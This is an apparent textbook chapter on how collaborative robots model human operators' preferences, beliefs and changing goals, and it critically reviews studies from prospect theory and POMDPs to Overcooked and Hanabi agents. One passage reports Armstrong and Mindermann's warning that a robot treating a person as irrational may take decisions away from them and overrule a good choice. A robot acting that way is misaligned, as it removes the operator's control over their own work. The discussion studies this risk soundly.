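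De Souza and colleagues turned these results into a utility for each answer. In simplified notation,

$$U_{\text{yes}}=(h-k)\,p+(h-\lambda k)\,w_{+}(p)$$

$$U_{\text{no}}=(k-h)(1-p)+(k-\lambda h)\,w_{-}(1-p)$$

*p* is the chance that the kit will be useful, *h* is the satisfaction of doing a good job, and *k* is how much the operator values keeping the kit. The first term in each formula is an ordinary average. The second adds loss aversion by multiplying what the operator gives up by λ. The operator gives up the kit by saying yes, or the chance to help by saying no. *k* falls as the operator uses more kits. The model predicts that the operator will choose the answer with the higher utility.

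The researchers obtained the weighting functions *w*<sub>+</sub> and *w*<sub>−</sub> by fitting curves to how often people said yes at each probability. But how often people say yes does not measure the weight they give to a probability, and the fitted curves have almost the opposite shape to Tversky and Kahneman's. For positively worded earthquake messages, the fitted curve gives a 20% chance a weight of 0.07 and a 60% chance a weight of 0.98, while Tversky and Kahneman's gives 0.26 and 0.47. The model is therefore weak evidence for prospect theory, however accurate it is.

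The researchers repeatedly fitted the model to three-quarters of the answers and tested it on the rest. The table compares the model's accuracy with that of a robot that always predicts yes. The robot's accuracy is calculated from the shares of yes answers in the paper.

| Mission | Chance of success | Model correct | Always predicting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Any | 82% | 65% |
| Earthquake | 40–60% | 76% | 76% |
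| Mars | Any | 83% | 55% |
| Mars | 40–60% | 72% | 59% |

Much of the model's success across the full range of odds comes from easy cases, since most people will release a kit at 95% odds and keep it at 5%. In the earthquake mission, when the odds were close to even and a robot would most need help, the model did no better than always predicting yes. The paper does not compare the model with a simple cut-off, such as predicting yes whenever the chance is above 40%, but its fitted curves suggest that such a rule would have done about as well.

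The test answers came from the same people as the training answers, so the model's accuracy for a new operator is unknown. De Souza and colleagues intended the model to be used for choosing wording that steers an operator towards a desired answer, so it must predict the effect of framing as well as the answer.

Researchers still use cumulative prospect theory. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses it to represent people who interact with AI agents. In *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory*, Zhang and Kjellström (2021) tested an alternative that uses mathematics from quantum theory. On two datasets with different levels of risk and time pressure, it predicted people's choices between two options better than a model based on cumulative prospect theory.

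### Preference or mistake?

A robot needs to know whether the operator's caution is a mistake if it advises the operator or chooses for them, but not if it only has to stay out of the operator's way. The textbook chapter *Preferences and Utility* makes the related point that prospect theory predicts human decisions better than standard utility theory, but is not necessarily the best rule for an artificial agent's own decisions.

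The operator who prefers a certain saving of 3 minutes might have either of these reasons:

- **The fourth minute is worth little to them.** With an α of 0.7 and accurate probabilities, the careful method scores 2.16 and the quick method 2.11. This is a preference, and the robot should respect it.
- **They give the 80% too little weight.** If every minute is worth the same but the weight is 0.607, the quick method scores 2.43 against 3. The operator might want the robot to remind them of the odds.

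A single choice cannot distinguish between these explanations, but additional choices could. For example, if the quick method worked 85% of the time, the first operator would switch to it and the second would not.

However, observing more choices cannot resolve a deeper ambiguity. The probability of each choice depends only on the product β*U*, so reversing the sign of both β and *U* leaves it unchanged. The operator's choices therefore cannot distinguish someone who likes adjoining parts and usually picks what they like from someone who dislikes adjoining parts and usually picks what they dislike, even though nobody would take the second description seriously.

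*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a utility function combined with a planner, meaning any procedure that turns a utility function into actions. It proves that for any behaviour and any utility function, some planner produces that behaviour from that utility function, even if only by ignoring the utility function. So even a robot that could predict what the operator would do in every possible situation could not rule out any utility function. It could not find a safe compromise either, because whatever it did, its performance under at least one utility function would be at least half as bad as the worst possible.

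Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, does not resolve this kind of ambiguity. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the operator's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. A planner that ignores utility is barely longer than that, and reversing the signs of a sensible explanation adds only a few symbols. A realistic account of the operator's preferences and biases is probably longer than these absurd ones because it has to include details such as how strongly each bias acts in each situation. They argue for this last step but do not prove it, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language.

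All of these explanations predict the same behaviour, so the result is not a problem for a robot that uses the model only to anticipate the operator, but it matters when the robot acts on the preferences it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann also warn that a robot that models a person as irrational has a reason to take decisions away from them. If the robot has misread a preference as a mistake, it will overrule an operator who was choosing well.

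### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observation alone is not enough and that robots also need normative assumptions, which concern what people value or what counts as choosing well. Engineers already make one whenever they require β to be positive. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

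Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much could be learned about people's biases with a few assumptions. They simulated people collecting rewards on a grid. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged the chance of slipping, and some also chose partly at random. The researchers then trained a neural network to infer both how these people planned and what they valued. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person chooses fairly well or that the researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

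The researchers scored each method by how much reward a robot would earn if it pursued the values that the method had inferred:

| Method | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that people choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assume that people are noisy-rational | 80% |
| Learn their planning, assuming they choose fairly well | 86% |
| Learn their planning from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
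| Learn their planning with neither extra assumption | 3% |

The last method failed for the reason that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it was the best at predicting behaviour. For simulated people who made no errors, it predicted 72% of their actions on new grids, compared with 64% for the same method with the assumption that people choose fairly well. A robot can therefore predict its operator's actions better than a robot using another method and still be almost completely wrong about what the operator wants.

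Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed because the neural network was a poor substitute for exact planning. When the simulated people made no errors, the robot earned 98% of the reward with an exact model of their planning, compared with about 87% with the learned planner. The study involved no real people. In a factory, an engineer could create tasks with known rewards by paying operators for each minute saved during a few practice jobs. The robot could then learn how the operators handle risk, provided they handle it the same way in their normal work.

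### How much error a model can tolerate

Any model of an operator will be slightly wrong, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small errors in the model can lead to large errors about what the operator wants. For any set of recorded actions, they construct an imaginary person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's but whose true utility weights are far from the ones the robot infers. This person's behaviour differs from the model's at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The construction also requires continuous actions, such as how hard to push a part, so it does not apply directly to a choice between part A and part B.

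Their second result is more encouraging. If θ\* stands for the person's true weights and θ̃ for the inferred ones, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right]\le\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where *D* is the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's, and *c* measures how sharply the logarithms of the action probabilities curve as the weights change. With *c* = 2 and *D* = 0.04, the typical error in the weights is at most 0.2. Because the formula limits the squared error, halving that limit to 0.1 means reducing *D* to a quarter, or 0.01.

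The main condition is roughly that if raising a weight starts to make an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Most ordinary preferences seem to work this way, though Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the rule. The exact condition is stricter: the probabilities must curve in every direction in every situation. A single choice between A and B cannot satisfy this when the robot estimates weights for both adjacency and reach, because the two weights can change together in ways that leave the probabilities unchanged. The guarantee therefore does not cover the bench example as it stands, though the same tendency may well hold there.

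In their experiments, Hong and colleagues estimated one unknown number at a time. In grid worlds, the number was the reward for reaching a goal, and the simulated people were short-sighted or underestimated the chance of slipping. In a spacecraft-landing game, it was the position of the landing pad. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the estimate.

They also recorded ten real people playing the landing game and trained a network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a robot that assumed near-perfect piloting would infer the wrong landing site. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation network into the robot's model, its estimate of the intended site improved steadily. This suggests that even a partial correction for a known bias helps, at least when the robot has only one thing to infer.

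### Evidence from outside the choices

Another way to separate preferences from mistakes is to find out how the person reached the decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls a confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, yet both explain the call. An observer who could see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence could tell which goal she had, as long as they interpreted her reasoning correctly.

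To learn why an operator prefers the careful method, a robot can ask how often they expect the quick method to work. If the operator says 60%, they believe it saves only 2.4 minutes on average, so the careful method is a sensible choice based on a false belief. Telling them the true figure is 80% might change their mind. If they already know it is 80% and still choose the careful method, more information about the odds will not help. The robot could point out that the quick method saves more time on average, but the operator, or whoever is responsible for the schedule, should decide whether the extra 12 seconds are worth the risk.

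## Tracking intentions and beliefs that change during the work

An operator who took part A at nine o'clock may take part B at eleven, although the bench looks the same. They may have switched to a different version of the product, noticed that the glue under A is wet, or developed a sore shoulder. An operator who welcomed the robot's help all morning may also want to be left alone after it drops a part. A model with fixed weights for adjacency and reach cannot represent these changes.

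Engineers represent changes in the operator's intentions and beliefs with a hidden state, a fact that affects what happens but that the robot cannot observe directly. The robot has to estimate this state from what the operator does.

### Observing, updating and acting

The standard method is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards as the Markov decision process that Nikolaidis and Shah used for cross-training, and adds observation probabilities, which give the chance of each signal in each hidden state. Since the robot doesn't know the true state, it keeps a belief, which is a probability for every possible state, and chooses its actions based on that belief.

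Suppose the hidden state is whether the operator needs help with a part, and the robot initially gives this a probability of 30%. An operator who needs help makes a long pause with a probability of 0.8, and one who doesn't makes a long pause with a probability of 0.2. The operator pauses, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{needs help}\mid\text{pause})=\frac{0.3\times 0.8}{0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.2}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}=0.63$$

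Suppose needed help scores 10 points, unwanted help scores −8 and doing nothing scores 0. Offering help before the pause then scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6 on average, and offering it after the pause scores 0.63 × 10 − 0.37 × 8 = 3.34. The robot should therefore wait at first and offer help after the pause. Offering help is better than doing nothing when the probability that the operator needs it is above about 44%.

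A POMDP also takes into account what the robot will learn by waiting. Suppose the initial probability were 50%. Offering help immediately would then be worth an average of 1 point, while waiting and offering help only after a long pause would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.2 points. So even though an immediate offer would help on average, the robot should wait unless the delay reduces the score by more than 2.2 points.

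The last ingredient is change. Before each new observation, the robot works out how the state might have changed since the previous one. The full update is

$$b'(s')\propto O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

Here *b*(*s*) is the old belief in state *s*, and *T* is the probability that the state changes from *s* to *s′* after the robot's action *a*. *O* is the probability of observation *o* in the new state. The symbol ∝ means the robot rescales the results to add up to 1.

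Suppose that between one observation and the next, an operator who is managing alone has a 10% chance of getting stuck, and a stuck operator has a 20% chance of solving the problem alone. The robot starts with a 30% estimate that the operator is stuck, and it sees no long pauses in its first five observations. The operator then gets stuck, and the robot sees a long pause in every observation after that.

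| | Robot assumes the state is fixed | Robot allows for change |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of needing help after five observations without a pause | 0.04% | 3.4% |
| After one pause | 0.2% | 36% |
| After two pauses | 0.7% | 69% |
| Pauses before the robot offers help | 6 | 2 |

The robot that assumes a fixed state has become so sure of itself that it ignores the operator for much too long.

### Short-term states and types of worker

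A real pause has more than two possible explanations. *FABRIC* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that tries to distinguish several of them. A person and a robot arm at a conveyor belt sort coloured cubes into containers. The sorting rules appear only briefly on a screen, so people forget them, lose concentration and tire. The job belongs to the person, and the robot has to judge when to step in. The team earns more points when the person places a cube correctly than when the robot does.

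Its POMDP has two stages. The first estimates whether the person is attentive, motivated and capable, and the second whether they need help. The evidence is nine yes-or-no observations, such as whether the person is idle, is looking around or has just misplaced a cube. The robot can wait, point at the cube as a reminder, signal that it is about to take over, or place the cube itself. A long pause from someone who has mostly been right suggests they are thinking, whereas the same pause after a decline in performance suggests tiredness.

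Other characteristics, such as expertise, usually change more slowly. A second level of the system therefore chooses one of 20 policies before each task. Each policy comes from a version of the POMDP with different probabilities, for example one in which people tire faster. The system compares the person's behaviour with that of 16 simulated types of worker with extreme levels of expertise, stamina, attention and willingness to collaborate. After each task it updates the probability of each type, then picks the policy with the best chance of beating the score it currently expects.

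The most likely type does not settle the choice alone. Suppose the robot gives a 60% probability that the person is a beginner and 40% that they are an expert. An eager policy has a 70% chance of beating the expected score with a beginner but only 10% with an expert, for an overall chance of 46%. A patient policy has chances of 30% and 80%, for an overall 50%. The robot would choose the patient policy, although the person is probably a beginner. (These numbers are invented.)

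Most of the system's experience came from simulation. Each policy was run with each type of simulated worker for 90 tasks, 28,800 in all. In two earlier papers, Görür's team reported that each level made simulated teamwork more efficient and natural. But the designers gave the simulated workers the states of mind that the robot's model was built to detect, such as tiredness and inattention, so success with them shows that the method works when people behave as the designers imagined.

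The first experiment with people tested only the short-term level. Fourteen participants worked with the POMDP robot and with a reactive robot that followed fixed rules. The reactive robot decided that a person needed help whenever the person went too long without a placement, was out of view, or made a mistake. Participants used warning gestures to tell a robot to stop, and they gave the reactive robot 3.6 times as many as the POMDP robot. They trusted the POMDP robot slightly more (4.43 out of 5, against 4.05). Eleven of the 14 picked it as the robot that was learning and adapting better, although its model did not learn during the experiment.

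The share of cubes that the team sorted correctly did not differ significantly between the two robots. The POMDP robot scored significantly higher on Görür and colleagues' measure of task efficiency, which multiplies the team's success rate by the share of cubes that the person placed correctly. On this measure, a team can score higher while sorting fewer cubes correctly. If a person and a robot correctly place five cubes each, they score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while a person who gets no help and misplaces two cubes out of ten scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The experiment is good evidence that the POMDP robot interrupted people less, but not that the team sorted better. A reactive robot with a longer time limit might also have interrupted less.

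The second experiment tested the whole system, without a comparison robot, on 11 new participants who did eight tasks each. Before the fifth task, the robot changed policy for about half of the participants and mostly left the cubes to them. Warnings fell by 20%, but the team's success also fell. After further policy changes before the sixth task, efficiency rose by 14%. Over the session, participants warned the robot less and trusted it more. They were also getting better at a task designed to reward practice, so the improvement cannot be credited to the choice of policy alone. Görür and colleagues acknowledge that the system still needs to be compared with the best single policy.

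### Inferring what the operator believes

A robot that estimates only goals can misread an operator who has a false belief. Suppose a bench has screws in the left bin and washers in the right, and a colleague swaps the contents while the operator is away. The operator returns and reaches for the left bin. The robot assigns a 90% probability to the operator not knowing about the swap, and equal probabilities to screws and washers as the goal.

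| What the operator believes | What they want | Probability before the reach | Would they reach left? | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has moved | Screws | 45% | Yes | 90% |
| Nothing has moved | Washers | 45% | No | 0% |
| The contents have been swapped | Screws | 5% | No | 0% |
| The contents have been swapped | Washers | 5% | Yes | 10% |

The operator probably wants screws, even though they are reaching for the washers. A robot that assumed the operator knew what was in each bin would infer that they wanted washers and might fetch more.

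Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Psychologists test it in children with a similar story, in which Sally puts a ball in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out of the room. The child has to predict where Sally will look. Bayesian theory of mind turns this reasoning into a calculation:

$$P(\text{belief, goal}\mid\text{action})\propto P(\text{action}\mid\text{belief, goal})\,P(\text{belief, goal})$$

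The robot estimates the person's belief and goal together, because the same action can point to opposite goals under different beliefs. It can also update its estimate of that belief by tracking what the person has been able to see.

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a virtual robot that tidies a room. The model updates its estimate of a person's beliefs as the robot moves around and new things come into view. It also uses later events to revise its estimate of earlier beliefs. Planning for every combination of beliefs and situations would take too much computation, so the robot learns to collect and deliver objects as separate subtasks.

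In their experiment, 110 people each spent about ten minutes with the robot online. They first saw where a teddy bear and a ball were. Then fog covered the room and the program swapped the toys. The robot asked whether to start on the left or the right, and its next move depended on which of four versions the participant had been randomly assigned:

- **Beliefs and desires.** The robot went to the chosen side, explained that someone seemed to have moved the toys, and asked whether to pick up this one or go to the other.
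- **Beliefs only.** It mentioned the swap but carried on without asking.
- **Desires only.** It went to the chosen side and announced that it was picking up the object the participant had suggested, although this was now the wrong toy.
- **Neither.** It went to the side the participant had not chosen and said only that it was picking up the object.

Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how well they understood what the robot was doing, how well they could predict its next move, and how closely its behavior matched their expectations. They also answered four questions about whether it seemed to have a theory of mind. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the robot was more transparent and reduced misunderstandings when it considered both desires and beliefs.

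The result is better evidence for telling people when something has moved than for modelling their beliefs. The four robots differed in what they told participants as well as in what they inferred, and a robot that announced every object it found in an unexpected place would have given the same warning without modelling anyone's beliefs. It would also announce things people already knew, which an operator might find tiresome over a full shift. The experiment did not test this, because each participant encountered only one surprise. The ratings also measure how well people understood the robot, not how accurately it inferred their beliefs.

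### When the operator changes their mind

An operator's goals can change as well as their beliefs. A POMDP can allow for this with transition probabilities, just as it allows for an operator getting stuck, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. But some old evidence may still be relevant. Suppose an operator who is building a chair fits two legs and fetches the backrest, then decides to build a stool instead, which needs the legs but not the backrest. The robot has to discount some of the earlier evidence to stop expecting a chair, but if it discards all of it, it loses track of the legs.

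*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the robot keep up to three lists of the person's past actions that might belong to the current goal. The robot adds each new action to every list and checks whether each list fits a known way of reaching a goal. If none fits, it concludes that the goal has probably changed. It then discards old actions, starting with those useful for the fewest goals, until the remaining actions and the latest one all fit the same goal. In the chair example, it would discard the backrest before the legs.

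The test used a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes. Some simulated cooks kept to one recipe, some switched once, and some switched once and also had a 10% chance of making a mistake at each step. The researchers ran all 870 combinations of a first and a second recipe three times. When the cooks switched, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps than one using an earlier method, which updates its probabilities from the most recent action. The new robot also chose actions to make the cook reveal the recipe, which the earlier method does not do, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from detecting the switch.

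The researchers also tried the method on a real robot, with one of them acting as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait, and the robot detected the change when the cook put the yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The test shows that the system can run on real equipment, but it gives little evidence of how the robot would cope with an operator who hesitates, changes their mind twice or does something for no obvious reason.

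### Actions that make a partner reveal their goal

A robot doesn't have to wait for an informative choice. It can sometimes create one, much as a robot can learn more about an operator's preferences by moving one of the parts before they choose. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, look for situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. They call these critical decision points and find them by adding up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

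$$M(s)=\sum_{i<j}D(\pi_i,\pi_j)$$

Here π<sub>*i*</sub> gives the probabilities of the person's next action in situation *s* if they have goal *i*, and *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For example, *D* could be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities for each action.

Suppose the operator is building either a chair or a stool. If it is a chair, they will next fit a leg with probability 60% or the backrest with probability 40%. If it is a stool, they will next fit a leg with probability 60% or a footrest with probability 40%. The disagreement between these predictions is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. If the robot fits the remaining legs itself, the operator can choose only the backrest or the footrest, and the disagreement rises to its maximum of 1. The operator's next action will then show which product they are building, and the robot's work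 will be useful in either case.

The planner looks several moves ahead and weighs how useful each action would be across the possible goals against how much the robot would learn. In simulations with the same 30 recipes, which took an average of 18.7 steps, it wasted very few steps:

| How the robot worked | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steered the cook towards critical decision points, using the full history | 0.7 |
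| Chose actions to gain as much information as possible | 7.0 |
| Steered towards critical decision points, ignoring past actions | 9.5 |
| Inferred the recipe from the cook's actions without steering | 11.0 |

These simulated cooks never made mistakes or switched recipes, and they followed the same recipe descriptions that the researchers used to train the robot's prediction model. In two demonstrations with a real robot and a researcher as the cook, the new method took one extra step in one and three in the other, while the other methods took seven to ten.

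The researchers also tried the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person has a reason to conceal their goal. The robot drove the hider towards places where the possible escape routes diverged, then moved out of sight to let the hider continue. With a researcher controlling the hider, the robot won in an average of 27 time steps. A robot that searched at random took 39 steps longer, and one that only tried to get close to the hider took 24 steps longer.

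In a workshop, an operator can usually just tell the robot that they are building a chair. A robot that learns from actions would be useful on a noisy construction site where workers wear hearing protection, an example Ghose and colleagues give. In quieter places, steering has a drawback that the simulations left out. If the robot takes all the legs for itself to learn the goal, an operator who likes fitting legs loses the job they wanted. Ghose and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in future, using a spoken instruction to narrow down the goal and actions to fill in the details.

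### Ambiguous signals and invented states

The estimate of 63% in the first example depends heavily on the assumption that operators who need no help seldom make long pauses. If they pause 60% of the time because the job requires thought, a pause raises the robot's estimate only from 30% to 36%, which is below the break-even point of 44%, so the robot should not offer help. Observing more pauses may not help either, because a naturally slow worker will pause at every step, and a robot that treats each pause as independent evidence will keep raising its estimate that the worker is stuck.

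Görür and colleagues found that their system could not always distinguish tiredness from inexperience when someone had been idle for a long time. This did little harm in their experiment because the robot offered more help in both cases. In a factory, though, a tired operator may need a break and a beginner may need instruction.

The robot's behavior can also change what a signal means. In the same study, some participants worked out when the robot usually took over and began to pause on purpose to request help whenever they had forgotten the rules. A robot whose observation probabilities came from people who had not yet learned this would underestimate how strongly a pause indicated a need for help. Two participants suggested that calling for help when they wanted it would be more efficient. A button would remove much of the ambiguity, though it would give the operator one more thing to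 think about.

A deeper problem is that designers choose which hidden states the model includes. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) models a worker's motivation and aggression at three levels each, and the robot infers both from how fast the worker moves. If the worker moves fast, the robot assigns a 70% probability to both being high, and if the worker moves slowly, it assigns an 80% probability to both being low. The robot can respond by trying to motivate the worker, assigning the task differently or changing its distance from the worker.

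The study had no human participants. It numerically simulated three tasks over 20 time steps, and Yusuf and colleagues warn that their parameter values are only for demonstration. The simulation shows that the calculation runs, but it cannot show that motivation and aggression are the right states or that speed reveals them. If an operator slowed down because the glue was still wet, this robot would infer a lack of motivation and might respond with encouragement. More data would not expose the mistake, just as it would not expose a missing feature in inverse reinforcement learning. Görür and colleagues had somewhat better grounds for their choice of states, since they asked participants in preliminary trials how they felt and used the answers to adjust the model.

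Adding states to cover more explanations quickly increases the computation required. The model of Yusuf and colleagues has 419,904 combinations of task, distance, activity and emotion, and one more emotion with three levels would raise this to about 1.26 million. To limit the computation, Yusuf and colleagues first calculate the best action for each combination as if the robot could observe it. During the work, the robot chooses an action by a weighted vote, in which each possible state counts toward its best action in proportion to the state's probability.

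This shortcut is fast, but it ignores how much is at stake. In the example of the pause, a 63% probability of needing help would win the vote even if the penalty for unwanted help were 80 points instead of 8, although offering help would then average −23 points. The vote also doesn't account for the value of waiting to learn more. Ignoring the stakes is worrying in a system that uses the same vote to decide how far to stay from a worker, because a large chance that nothing is wrong would outvote a small chance of a serious accident.

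Other systems save time by considering fewer possible futures. The robot of Görür and colleagues plans only from its current belief and needs up to about a second per decision on an ordinary computer. The 2025 kitchen robot looks three moves ahead, considers only the five most likely actions at each move, and still takes two to five seconds on a powerful graphics card. That delay is acceptable when a person and a robot take turns, as in the kitchen, but an operator who fits a part every few seconds would often take the next one before the robot finished planning.

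## Predicting choices with neural networks and language models

A utility formula or a POMDP can use only the features and states that its designers thought of. A neural network can learn from recordings which situations lead to which choices, without anyone specifying the reasons. But it needs far more data, and its predictions can be badly wrong in situations that the recordings do not cover.

### Cloning a person's choices

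Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce recorded human actions. Each training example pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that the person took. At the bench, the situation might be a list of numbers giving the parts already fitted, the distance to each remaining part and the position of the arm, and the action might be "take part A". The network gives every possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network's internal weights θ to minimise

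$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*a<sub>i</sub>* | *s<sub>i</sub>*) is the probability that the network assigned to the recorded action. An action with a predicted probability of 0.83 adds 0.19 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0.

The result is a policy with no utility behind it, so it may not carry over to a bench where the parts lie elsewhere.

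Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose a cloned model simulates an operator through a 20-step job, and in familiar situations it picks an action the operator would not have picked 2% of the time. If those errors had no consequences, it would make 0.4 of them per job. But an error can lead to a half-built product that never appears in the recordings, where the network can only guess. If it is wrong half the time from then on, the average rises to 2.0 errors per job, and to 6.7 in a job of 40 steps. (These numbers are invented.)

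Errors in a model trained to imitate the operator matter when the robot uses it to simulate many steps ahead, or when engineers use it as a practice partner for the robot. They matter much less when the robot predicts only the next choice and then watches what the operator does, because the operator's actual choice produces the next situation. The robot can also create situations unfamiliar to the model if the training data are recordings of two people working together, which contain no robot arm.

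### Practising with a cloned partner

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested clones of human players as practice partners in a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers designed five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks easily collide. In Coordination Ring, they have to move around a loop without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, they are separated, and neither can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, they do better by passing onions across a counter. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can do a different job faster.

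For each kitchen, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games between two people. They trained one clone on half the games, and another on the rest to stand in for a new person during tests. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other indefinitely, so the researchers made them move at random after three steps in the same place.

They then compared three kinds of agent (programs that control a cook). The first learned by self-play, practising with a copy of itself. The second practised within a small population of agents that learned together. The third practised with the clone and learned by trial and error, rather than by imitation, which actions scored well alongside it.

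The self-play agents did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with the stand-in, because they had learned habits that only a copy would share. In Asymmetric Advantages, for instance, they used one of the two pots and waited there for soup while their partner filled the other.

Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two. In some kitchens, people playing with it scored significantly higher than pairs of people had. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the clones were poor there. People also learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which narrowed the gap.

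The overall advantage over self-play was statistically significant (p = .01) only after the researchers excluded games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, it just missed significance (p = .06). A real operator might also block a new robot to see what it does.

The clones also predicted the participants' moves much better than the self-play agents did, so the result seems to show that a better model of people makes a better partner. Carroll and colleagues also suggested another explanation, which they thought unlikely. Clones behave more erratically than self-play agents, so practising with one exposes an agent to more situations, which might help even if the clone did not behave like a person. They proposed testing this by training an agent in many different kitchens.

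### Varied partners instead of human recordings

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) pursued the idea that varied training partners matter most. They trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points so that the agents would develop different habits. To represent different skill levels, they kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

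In games with 114 people, this agent delivered significantly more soups on average than a self-play agent or one trained with a cloned human, and people preferred it. In tests with a cloned human, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game when its practice partners had included unskilled ones, but only 4.7 when they had all been fully trained.

The comparison put the clone at a disadvantage, however, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and again used half of them for the practice partner. They report that their clones performed better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two.

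In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found some support for the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had set aside. They trained ten self-play agents separately, recorded the situations that arose when different agents played together, and started later practice games from those situations. Each agent still practised only with itself. The table shows average scores in the three kitchens where agents had trouble with unfamiliar partners.

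| Kitchen | Self-play agent with itself | With another self-play agent | With another agent, after practice from varied situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible plans. The experiment included no people, so it does not show how much of the difficulty with human partners has the same cause. But the result does mean that a high score in *Overcooked* is weak evidence that an agent understands its partner.

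### When human data helps

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly. Eighty people played with nine agents in Counter Circuit and in a harder kitchen where cooks could make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient spoiled the dish. In the harder kitchen, the clone-trained agent beat all earlier methods that used only artificial partners, contrary to the result of Strouse and colleagues.

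The best agent used data from both artificial players and humans. Liang and colleagues trained a network to compress each recorded game into a short list of numbers that represents a player's style, and to turn any such list back into a player. Choosing new numbers creates a new partner, much as choosing a new *w* creates a new operator at the bench. They trained this network mainly on artificial players, adjusted it with a few dozen human games, then generated partners with styles close to the human average. An agent that practised with these partners beat the best earlier method by 60% in Counter Circuit and 43% in the harder kitchen. A small set of human recordings seems more useful for choosing among simulated partners than as the only source of partners.

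The amount of human data matters even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes reduce a team's score to zero. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with networks that stood in for human partners and were trained on more than 100,000 human games. In the two-player game, these networks chose the same move as a person 63% of the time. The tested agents could learn from at most 1,858 two-player games. The last column shows how badly each agent's move probabilities fitted the moves people made, so lower is better.

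| How the agent learned | Average score | Misfit with human moves |
|---|---|---|
| A method that needs no human data (off-belief learning) | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Practised with a clone | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Practised with varied artificial partners | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Began as a clone, then practised while staying close to human play | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Practised only with itself | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.1 | 0.86 |

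The clone predicted human moves best but was by far the worst partner, scoring zero in at least half of its games. It imitated people well in familiar positions but failed in unfamiliar ones. The agent that practised with a clone was a good partner but would rarely have made the same moves as a person, because it had learned to respond to people rather than act like them.

When the clone was trained on the full set of games, the agent trained with it reached 22.6 and overtook the method without human data. But the clone and the stand-ins learned from the same games, which probably made the stand-ins unusually easy partners for the agent.

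### The contest in 2026

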